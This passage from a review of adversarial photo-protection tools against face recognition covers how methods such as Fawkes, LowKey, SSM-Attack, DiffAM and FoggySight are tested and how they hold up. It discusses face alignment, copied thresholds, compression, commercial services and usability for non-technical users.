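| SSM-Attack | three newer | 35.1% | 83.9% | 93.0% |

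The change adds little computation, since each round still runs every surrogate once. It also hardly affects the picture, as SSIM rose from 0.890 to 0.893 for SSM-Attack and fell from 0.641 to 0.633 for the momentum loop. Randomly rescaling the photo in each round, without using landmarks, achieved about half of SSM-Attack's gain on the standard recognizers.

On the newer recognizers, the two tests still differ by about nine points, and old surrogates seem to cause much of that gap. When Parlayıcı and colleagues added one newer model to the surrogates, the momentum loop's protection with alignment against the Glint360K network rose from 60.3% to 86.0%, and the gap shrank from 10.3 to 3.3 points.

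With the old surrogates, a loop that used only aligned crops protected 75.3% of photos on the Glint360K network, 15 points more than the mixed version, which used the whole photo in half of its rounds. The mixed version does better if an operator skips alignment, but few operators are likely to do so. A tool for real use should therefore probably calculate on aligned crops alone.

Parlayıcı and colleagues point out that the idea is not new. In 2021, Cherepanova and colleagues calculated LowKey's perturbations through detection, alignment and resizing, and tested the protected photos against other photos of the same person. Most later studies dropped both practices.

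### When the operator uses a different detector

Detectors draw different boxes around the same face, which matters if a system crops to the box without aligning the face. Croft, Du and colleagues isolated this effect in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition* (2025) by using the same ArcFace model to compute and test the perturbations. They ran LowKey (with a single surrogate), the momentum loop and TIP-IM on 3,000 celebrity photos with seven detectors.

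Protection was 99% to 100% when the same detector was used to calculate the perturbation and to test it. LowKey's protection fell to 22% when it used crops from the MediaPipe detector and the recognizer used crops from OpenCV. It also fell to about half with several other pairs, for example to 54% with MediaPipe in the calculation and RetinaFace in the test. Detectors that draw similar boxes were nearly interchangeable. For example, LowKey still protected 99% of photos with MTCNN in the calculation and RetinaFace in the test. The interpolation method, the formula that blends neighbouring pixels during shrinking, made little difference.

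Alignment makes protection depend much less on the detector, because it brings every face to the same template. When Parlayıcı and colleagues tested with RetinaFace instead of MTCNN, protection changed from 24.4% to 25.2% for the momentum loop and from 86.0% to 84.5% for SSM-Attack.

Croft and colleagues also found that a perturbation can weaken its own protection by shifting the box the detector draws around the face. With the same detector and model throughout, the similarity between photos altered by LowKey and their owners rose from −0.58 to −0.30 when the detector had to find the face again in the altered photo. Parlayıcı and colleagues saw the opposite effect in their table of steps. They attribute the difference to where the program computes the perturbation. A perturbation fitted to an exact crop weakens when the crop moves, while one computed on the whole photo doesn't depend on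 a particular crop.

As a remedy, Croft and colleagues average the loss over nine differently cropped or resized versions of the photo in each round. For LowKey with MTCNN, this raised protection on OpenCV crops from 66% to 90%. But it needs about nine times as many passes through the surrogate, so calculating through alignment suits a phone or laptop better.

### Results on Face++ and Amazon

Parlayıcı and colleagues submitted 99 or 100 photos per method to two commercial services. The table compares the results with those for the same photos on IR152, a model they had left out of the calculation. Amazon's figures use its default threshold of 80.

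| Method | IR152, whole photo | IR152, aligned | Face++ | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum loop | 72% | 13% | 13.1% | 8% |
| Momentum loop, calculated through alignment | 76% | 65% | 56.6% | 54% |
| SSM-Attack | 100% | 72% | 61.6% | 18% |
| SSM-Attack, calculated through alignment | 99% | 99% | 88.9% | 74% |

The aligned laboratory test differed from the results on Face++ by an average of 7.2 points, compared with 31.7 for the whole-photo test. On Amazon, the differences were 23.8 points for the aligned test and 48.2 for the whole-photo test. Alignment makes a laboratory test more realistic, but an unknown commercial model can still be harder to mislead than the laboratory models.

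Amazon's default threshold of 80 also makes the methods look more effective than they would at a lower threshold. No pair of strangers scored above 10, so an operator could lower the threshold to 10 and probably still make few mistakes. At that threshold, the best method protected only 21% of photos, and the original momentum loop protected none. Photos altered by that loop scored 94 on average against their originals. Calculating the perturbation through alignment lowered the average to 63, which is still far above the score of any pair of strangers.

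These results look much worse than LowKey's in 2021, when Amazon found the right person for only 0.6% of probes. The tests differ in ways that favour LowKey, which compared the protected photos with other photos of the person, set no fixed limit on the visible change and used smaller pictures. Amazon may also have changed its model since then.

### Thresholds copied from study to study

Ten of the 13 methods in the survey use the same four thresholds. Parlayıcı and colleagues traced these thresholds to code from July 2021 but found no explanation of how they were calculated. The researchers checked the four thresholds on the same 500 unaltered photos they had used to set their own.

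| Model | Copied threshold | Correct threshold, aligned | Correct threshold, whole photo | Strangers matched, aligned | Strangers matched, whole photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IR152 | 0.167 | 0.179 | 0.202 | 1.4% | 2.3% |
| IRSE50 | 0.241 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 1.8% | 3.7% |
| FaceNet | 0.409 | 0.467 | 0.483 | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| MobileFace | 0.302 | 0.288 | 0.402 | 0.8% | 5.4% |

The false match rate should be 1%. The copied thresholds come fairly close to that on aligned faces but are too low for whole photos, because photos of different people often have similar backgrounds and framing, which makes them resemble each other more.

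A threshold that is too low makes dodging look less successful and impersonation look more successful. Suppose a protected photo has a similarity of 0.35 on MobileFace in a whole-photo test. This is a match at the copied threshold of 0.302 but not at the correct threshold of 0.402. The copied threshold therefore turns a successful dodge into a failure if the photo is compared with its owner, and a failed impersonation into a success if it is compared with the person it should imitate.

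The error from using copied thresholds is large enough to change conclusions. With the correct thresholds, AMT-GAN's impersonation rate in the whole-photo test fell from 30.2% to 14.1% and DiffAM's from 31.6% to 14.7%. For dodging, the momentum loop's loss from alignment grew from 19.3 to 30.5 points, because the copied thresholds had understated the whole-photo result.

Using the correct thresholds also removed the apparent harm from alignment to impersonation. With the copied thresholds, AMT-GAN seemed to lose 12.8 points when the test included alignment. With the correct ones, it lost 1.3 points, which is within the margin of error, and DiffAM gained 8.1, almost entirely on MobileFace. Parlayıcı and colleagues therefore establish harm from alignment only for dodging. The main problem with published impersonation rates is incorrect thresholds.

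Even an accurate impersonation rate does not show that a photo has stopped matching its owner. *Rethinking Impersonation and Dodging Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* explains why a photo can match the chosen person on an unknown model and still match its owner. On the surrogate model, the program often moves the photo only just past the boundaries for matching the chosen person and for no longer matching its owner, and these boundaries lie elsewhere on another model.

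### Rerunning DiffAM

DiffAM's paper reports an average impersonation rate of 75.79%. When Parlayıcı and colleagues ran the released program, again using the copied thresholds and whole photos, they measured 31.6%. DiffAM's own scoring code gave 30.8% on the same pictures, so the drop from the reported rate arose when the program generated the photos.

The researchers who did the rerun do not call the published figure wrong, because their test differed from the paper's. The paper averages results over five reference make-up styles, while the released program uses one by default. Running all five raised the result in a smaller test from 33.8% to 40.0%, which closed only 15% of the gap. The paper also divides 1,000 photos among four target people, whereas the rerun used the same 100 photos for each target. Results on IRSE50 also varied between two computers with identical settings, from 53%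 on one to 49% on the other.

The rate on IRSE50 ranged from 49% to 81% depending only on the make-up style. An average over several styles hides this variation, but a user gets the protection of the one style they pick. Someone who downloads the program and keeps the default settings should expect a result closer to the rerun's than to the paper's.

### Compression and resizing after upload

A posted photo usually changes again before a search company copies it. JPEG compression, for example, discards fine detail, and it discards more at lower quality settings. Parlayıcı and colleagues compressed photos in their whole-photo test. Zhang, Yi and colleagues compressed photos protected with LowKey and with their own method, which uses low and middle frequencies.

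| Method | No or minimal compression | Quality 75 | Quality 50 | Quality 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum loop | 55.9% | – | 35.5% | 28.7% |
| SSM-Attack | 93.2% | – | 92.9% | 92.0% |
| LowKey | 83.4% | 80.7% | 78.7% | – |
| Low and middle frequencies | 96.9% | 96.3% | 95.9% | – |

Compression nearly halves the protection of the momentum loop and barely affects the coarser perturbations. Cherepanova and colleagues also found that it had only a small effect on LowKey's protection against commercial services. Conversion to JPEG raised the share of probes that Microsoft's service recognised from 0.1% to 0.2%. The share for which Amazon's service had the right person among its 50 closest matches rose from 2.4% to 3.8%.

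Some methods simulate JPEG compression while calculating the perturbation. In tests by Zhang, Yi and colleagues, a perturbation made this way for quality 75 protected 73.9% of photos at that setting and 70.1% at quality 50. This small drop gives little support to their objection that such a perturbation fits only one quality setting. A stronger objection is that LowKey, which does not simulate JPEG, protected more photos at both settings. Guo, Zhou and colleagues (2024) propose a simpler remedy in *Improving the JPEG-resistance of Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition by Interpolation Smoothing*. In each round, their program shrinks the altered photo, calculates the next change on the small version and enlarges it again, which smooths away fine detail.

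Protection for a photo on social media has to survive more than JPEG compression. *Generating Robust Adversarial Examples against Online Social Networks (OSNs)* (2023) points out that platforms also process pictures in several other ways and that their JPEG settings vary. *Three-in-One* (2024) simulates a platform with JPEG compression at quality 60, resizing by a factor of 1.5 and a slight blur.

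Resizing could weaken protection more than compression does, because it changes the sampling positions, and a shift of half an input pixel removed most of the momentum loop's protection on IR152. Blurring also weakens protection unless the program accounts for it. Cherepanova and colleagues blurred protected photos before passing them to eight recognizers. When LowKey's calculation left out a blurred copy, the right person was among the 50 closest matches for 65% to 79% of probes. Including the blurred copy reduced this to between 3% and 10%.

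Large photos are harder to protect than small ones. Cherepanova and colleagues attribute this to the unknown detection, alignment and rescaling steps in commercial services, which alter a large photo more than a small one. With LowKey on full-size photos, Amazon's 50 closest matches included the right person for 32.5% of probe photos. That share fell to 11% when the gallery held only five photos of each person instead of about 17, and to 19% when the probe photos were small, like faces from a security camera.

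### A checklist for a claimed success rate

- Did the test detect, align and crop the face? A whole-photo result for dodging may be far too high, or too low if the method computes its perturbation on an aligned crop.
- Does the rate measure dodging? If it measures impersonation, look for a separate dodging rate.
- Which threshold did the researchers use, and what share of strangers does it match on photos prepared in the same way? Four values copied from an earlier study do not answer this.
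- If there is no threshold, how many of the closest matches had to show somebody else? For FaceCloak, Yahn and colleagues report a rate about six points lower for the closest five than for the closest one.
- Did the researchers compare the protected photo with other photos of the person, and how many of these did the gallery contain?
- Did they leave the tested recognizer out of the calculation, and does it differ from the surrogates in age, training photos and input size? The lowest rate is more informative than the average.
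- How large was the perturbation budget, and how large were the photos? A good result on small portraits may not hold for pictures straight from a phone.
- Did the photos go through compression and resizing before the test?
- How many photos did they test? SSM-Attack's 88.9% on Face++ comes from 99 photos, and its margin of error runs from about 82% to 95%.
- Does the released program produce the published result with its default settings?

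## Using the tools without technical training

Many newer methods come as research code, such as the scripts from Salar and colleagues, and running them takes some programming knowledge. Fawkes, a program for a home computer, and LowKey, a website, are easier to try, but both rely on methods from 2021 or earlier.

### Fawkes on a home computer

According to BGR's *This Free App Protects Your Photos From Facial Recognition* (2026), people could still download Fawkes for Windows, Mac and Linux in early 2026, but there was no phone version. Suppose the woman from the earlier examples has just taken a photo on her phone and wants to protect it. She has to:

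1. Copy the photo to a computer.
2. Download the program from its developers' website. Softpedia's *Fawkes 1.0* lists a size of 593 megabytes for the Windows version.
3. Open the program, select the photo and press a button.
4. Wait about 60 seconds, the time that Shan and colleagues give in their instructions for one photo on an ordinary processor.
5. Compare the result with the original.
6. Copy the altered photo back to the phone and post it.

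A user can select a whole album at once, but processing 500 photos would take more than eight hours. A good graphics card would not help, because the packaged program cannot use one. To change that, the user would have to download the source code and replace one of its software libraries.

The second step is easy to get wrong because OlderGeeks, a download site, offers version 0.3 from August 2020. It lacks the improvements of April 2021, when the developers switched to ArcFace surrogates and made the program choose among models at random. Someone who uses the older version gets weaker protection and has no reason to suspect it.

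Mac users may not get past the third step. If the Mac blocks a program from an unidentified developer, the instructions on OlderGeeks tell them to open the security settings and click "Open Anyway", which is risky advice for a program from an unofficial site. In October 2023, a user reported on GitHub, the site that hosts the source code, that Fawkes would not start on macOS 13.6 because the system could not check it for malware. That report was still open in April 2024, as was one from November 2022 about a failed installation of the command-line version. A video accompanying BGR's article shows the program working on Windows 11.

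The last update to Fawkes was in May 2022, according to BGR. Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, lists a change to the source code on 2 August 2023, but that change may not have reached the packaged program. In March 2025, the project had 42 open problem reports and requests. Fawkes still exists, but its users therefore can't count on anyone to fix it when a system update breaks it or a new face recognition model defeats it.

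The main advantage of Fawkes over a website is privacy. It works offline, so the unprotected photos never leave the computer (Đuđić, 2026, *This Free App Protects Your Face From Facial Recognition*).

### LowKey in a browser

LowKey needs no installation. The user uploads a photo, gives an email address and waits about half a minute.

LowKey's website doesn't give a version number or the date of its last update. A website can also stay online after the server behind it has stopped processing photos, so the only reliable test is to upload one. The woman should test with a photo that is already public, so that she loses nothing if the service no longer works.

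She should also look closely at the result. Biometric Update's *Webtool changes headshots just enough to trick face biometrics scrapers* compared the effect to poor digital ageing. With a stronger effect, a photo of the actor Tom Hanks was no longer believable. The website mentions no strength setting, so if she dislikes the result, she can only keep the photo offline or post it unprotected.

### Decisions the user cannot make well

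Users first need to decide whether the tool suits their purpose. In 2020, a reporter tested Fawkes for an article that ABS-CBN News published as *This tool could protect your photos from facial recognition*. Shawn Shan, one of the developers, made the changes as extreme as possible because the program was not designed for the reporter's experiment. Fawkes is meant to corrupt a model trained on many photos of a person, not to stop Facebook from recognising that person in a single picture. Someone who wants to hide one picture on a dating profile could easily miss this distinction. The developers said that people should ideally alter every photo they upload.

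To choose the right tool, a person would also have to know which recognizer the operator uses and whether the photo will be used in a training set, in a gallery or as a probe. Hardly anyone outside the operator's company knows this. Users of Fawkes 1.0 don't have to choose a surrogate model, but its developers had to guess which one to use.

In the command-line version of Fawkes, the user next chooses a strength by typing low, mid or high as part of a command, such as "fawkes -d ./imgs --mode low". The instructions say only that a higher mode changes the photo more and protects it better, without estimating how much protection each mode gives. BGR describes the ordinary Windows program as a simple window for selecting photos and starting the calculation, and refers people who want more settings to separate versions. People who avoid the command line may therefore be unable to choose the strength.

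The low mode is probably a poor choice for users who can pick a setting, though it will tempt them because they can see the damage to a photo but not the lack of protection. A GitHub user complained in September 2021 that the low mode did not work, and Merino and King later found that it gave very little protection against a commercial recognizer. Even the high mode may not be enough. When Cherepanova and colleagues tested an early version of Fawkes at its highest setting, Amazon's 50 closest matches included the right person for 94.9% of probes, compared with 95.4% without any protection, so Fawkes made almost no difference for an operator who reads a list of candidates. A cautious user would choose the strongest setting and keep the photo offline if the result looks unacceptable.

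### No warning when protection fails

Users cannot tell by looking at a photo whether the perturbation has worked. The Fawkes instructions include the question "How do I know my images are secure?", and the answer given, still there in March 2025, is that test scripts "will be ready shortly". Scripts would be little help to people who chose a packaged program because they do not write code.

Protection can also stop working after the photo is online. NDTV quotes Emily Wenger, one of the developers of Fawkes, as saying that Microsoft's Azure service "suddenly somehow became robust" to photos altered by the program. According to BGR, the researchers found evidence in early 2021 that Microsoft's model had been trained to withstand Fawkes, and they quickly updated it. The researchers noticed the change through their own testing, but ordinary users had no such warning.

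BGR suggests uploading the original and the altered photo to a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Gemini and asking whether they show the same person. This is a poor substitute for a face search because the two pictures have the same clothes, pose and background, so the chatbot can match them without comparing the faces. Even if the chatbot says they show different people, a face search company's network might still match them. The test also sends the unprotected photo to another company.

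A better test is to compare the altered photo with a different, already public photo of the same person on a commercial recognition service. This costs a fraction of a cent but requires a cloud account and usually some programming. Developers could instead build a basic check into their tools. After altering the photo, the program could run it through a recognizer not used as a surrogate and warn the user if the face still matched. This would take only a few extra forward passes.

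### Old photos and photos posted by friends

People who install Fawkes probably already have unprotected photos online. ID Tech Wire raised this problem in 2020, when Fawkes had 100,000 downloads and the internet held billions of unmodified photos. Friends keep adding more, and a face recognition operator who searches for the nearest match may need only one unprotected photo to identify someone.

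Unprotected photos also weaken protection against an operator who trains a model on each person. Wenger (2023), in *Reclaiming Data Agency in the Age of Ubiquitous Machine Learning*, shows that Fawkes protected people less as the operator obtained more of their original photos. As a remedy, she tested a Sybil account, an additional account with photos altered so that a recognizer mistakes them for photos of the user. The operator's model then learns two names for the same region of the embedding space and often gives the wrong one. Protection stayed high even when the operator had original photos, but the protection program and the operator used the same network in this experiment, which a real user can't arrange.

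*FoggySight* advises people to keep removing and untagging public photos, although this does not delete copies that a company has already made. If someone replaces an old photo with an altered version, an operator who copied the original can copy the altered one too, and use such pairs to train a network to remove the perturbation. Deleting the old photo without replacing it avoids this.

The woman can ask friends to leave her name out when they post new pictures, or offer to alter the pictures first. She depends on their cooperation every time, and she may never learn about some of the pictures.

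### FoggySight: hiding old photos among decoys

FoggySight is meant to make a person's old photos harder to find by surrounding them with decoys. Volunteers, known in the study as protectors, make the decoys by altering photos of themselves so that the embeddings land near those of the person they want to help. When somebody searches for that person with a street snapshot, the closest matches should be decoys that show many different people.

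To make a decoy from a photo x, the protector's program looks for the perturbation δ that will

minimise D( f(x + δ), v ), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every colour value i.

The target v can be the average embedding of the woman's known photos, because the embedding of a new photo of her will probably be close to that average. The program can instead use the embedding of one of her photos, picked at random for each decoy. To improve transfer, it varies the cropping and brightness in each round, adds noise and uses several surrogates.

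The researchers tested this on 19 people with 50 photos each, turning every photo into a decoy for each of the other 18 people. When the protectors could run the operator's own recognizer, two to four decoys per clean photo gave useful protection. Against Microsoft's Azure service, whose network they did not know, they needed 36 decoys per clean photo to bring the rate of correct identifications below 10%. They also had to raise the perturbation budget from 0.04 to 0.5 on the study's scale. Azure returned only the closest match, so the result does not show how often the right person would have appeared further down a list.

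#### How many people must take part

Suppose a search company has 20 clean photos of the woman. Protection against Azure takes 36 decoys for each clean photo, so she needs 720 decoys, or 72 protectors contributing ten each. If a friend posts another clean photo, she needs 36 more decoys.

Each decoy protects only the person it imitates. If everyone in a community wants protection, and members have an average of 100 clean photos each in the database, each member would need to post an average of 3,600 decoys. With access to the recognizer, 200 to 400 each would be enough, so *FoggySight* suggests that a law requiring companies to disclose their models could help. Without that access, members would have to post far more altered photos than many of them would want to.

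Even with enough decoys, the woman may still appear in the results. When the decoys imitated randomly chosen photos of the person, the 100 closest matches always included at least one genuine photo. Imitating the average embedding instead made this less likely, but the closest match was then more often a genuine photo. *FoggySight* recommends the scheme for creating doubt about who is in a picture, but calls it insufficient for people who must not be found.

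Protectors also take a risk. If one of them supplies most of the decoys, searches for the woman will repeatedly return that person, who may then face whatever the searcher intended for her. Somebody therefore has to ensure that no protector contributes a disproportionate share.

The study describes three ways to organise the work. A person could post decoys from several fake accounts, but this may break a platform's rules. Volunteers could use a phone app or browser extension, but some might run outdated versions or ignore the instructions. They would also need the embeddings of the person they were protecting, from which somebody might reconstruct that person's appearance. Finally, a social media company could coordinate everything.

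### Evidence from regular use

In their 2026 survey, Zhang and colleagues define three levels of evidence for whether a protection method is ready for use. Laboratory evidence comes from the researchers' own models. External evidence comes from human participants or from systems the researchers do not control, such as Amazon's service. Operational evidence requires sustained use.

They conclude that evidence for tools against face recognition rarely comes from outside the laboratory, though they do not apply these grades to individual tools of this kind. They do grade 34 tools that protect photos from image generators. Of these, 21 have laboratory evidence, 13 have external evidence and none has operational evidence.

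Fawkes comes closest to regular use among the tools described here. BGR reports more than 500,000 downloads by April 2021 and more than 840,000 by May 2022. The developers have given no newer figure. Nobody can tell from download counts how many photos people altered, whether they kept using Fawkes after the first try, or whether searches still found them. Researchers would have to follow users for months and regularly search for them with new photos to find out.

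Participants in the studies by Lagogiannis and colleagues and by Chandrasekaran and colleagues judged finished photos, so the studies don't measure how easily people can use the tools. Testing that would require observing people as they find the right download, choose a setting and decide whether a photo is safe to post.

### Protection by platforms and cameras

Zhang and colleagues list 43 privacy filters, most of them against face recognition. For 37 of the 43, the user has to act before uploading a photo. Three run on a platform's servers, and three are part of a physical object, such as a camera or a pair of glasses.

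A social media platform could spare users most of the work described above. It could alter every photo automatically, including those posted by a person's friends, and do so after its own compression and resizing so that these steps would not weaken the perturbation. It could also replace the perturbations when new recognizers appear, but this would not protect photos that a search company had already copied. If the platform ran FoggySight, it could assign the decoys without requiring users to trust one another. Photos on other websites would remain unprotected.

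Users would have to trust the platform instead. It would receive their names and unaltered photos, and could run face recognition on them. Users also could not easily check whether the platform's changes worked. This arrangement is reasonable for people who already upload photos to the platform and want to hide from outside search companies, but it would not hide them from the platform itself.

AdvFace, one of the three platform methods in the survey, assumes white-box access to the recognizer it has to mislead. A social media company has that access to its own model but not to Clearview AI's, and the research on platforms leaves this problem unsolved.

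The MIT Media Lab's equalAIs project, which built a web tool against face detection, proposed partnerships with platforms and a system for opting out of face tagging. It also considered marking photos with a "do not read" notice for people and machines. This notice wouldn't require a perturbation that works on unknown models, but it would only work if those running the face recognition systems cooperated. A company that copies billions of photos without permission is unlikely to obey the notice unless the law forces it to.

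Protection could start even earlier, in the camera itself. CamPro, a method from 2024, obscures identity in the camera's sensor before the device stores an image, so there is no unprotected version to leak. If manufacturers adopted it widely, it could protect people in photos taken by friends and strangers, which software on their own computers cannot do. But the camera's owner would not have an unaltered picture either, and might want one for a family portrait. People photographed by a stranger also could not tell whether the camera was protecting them.
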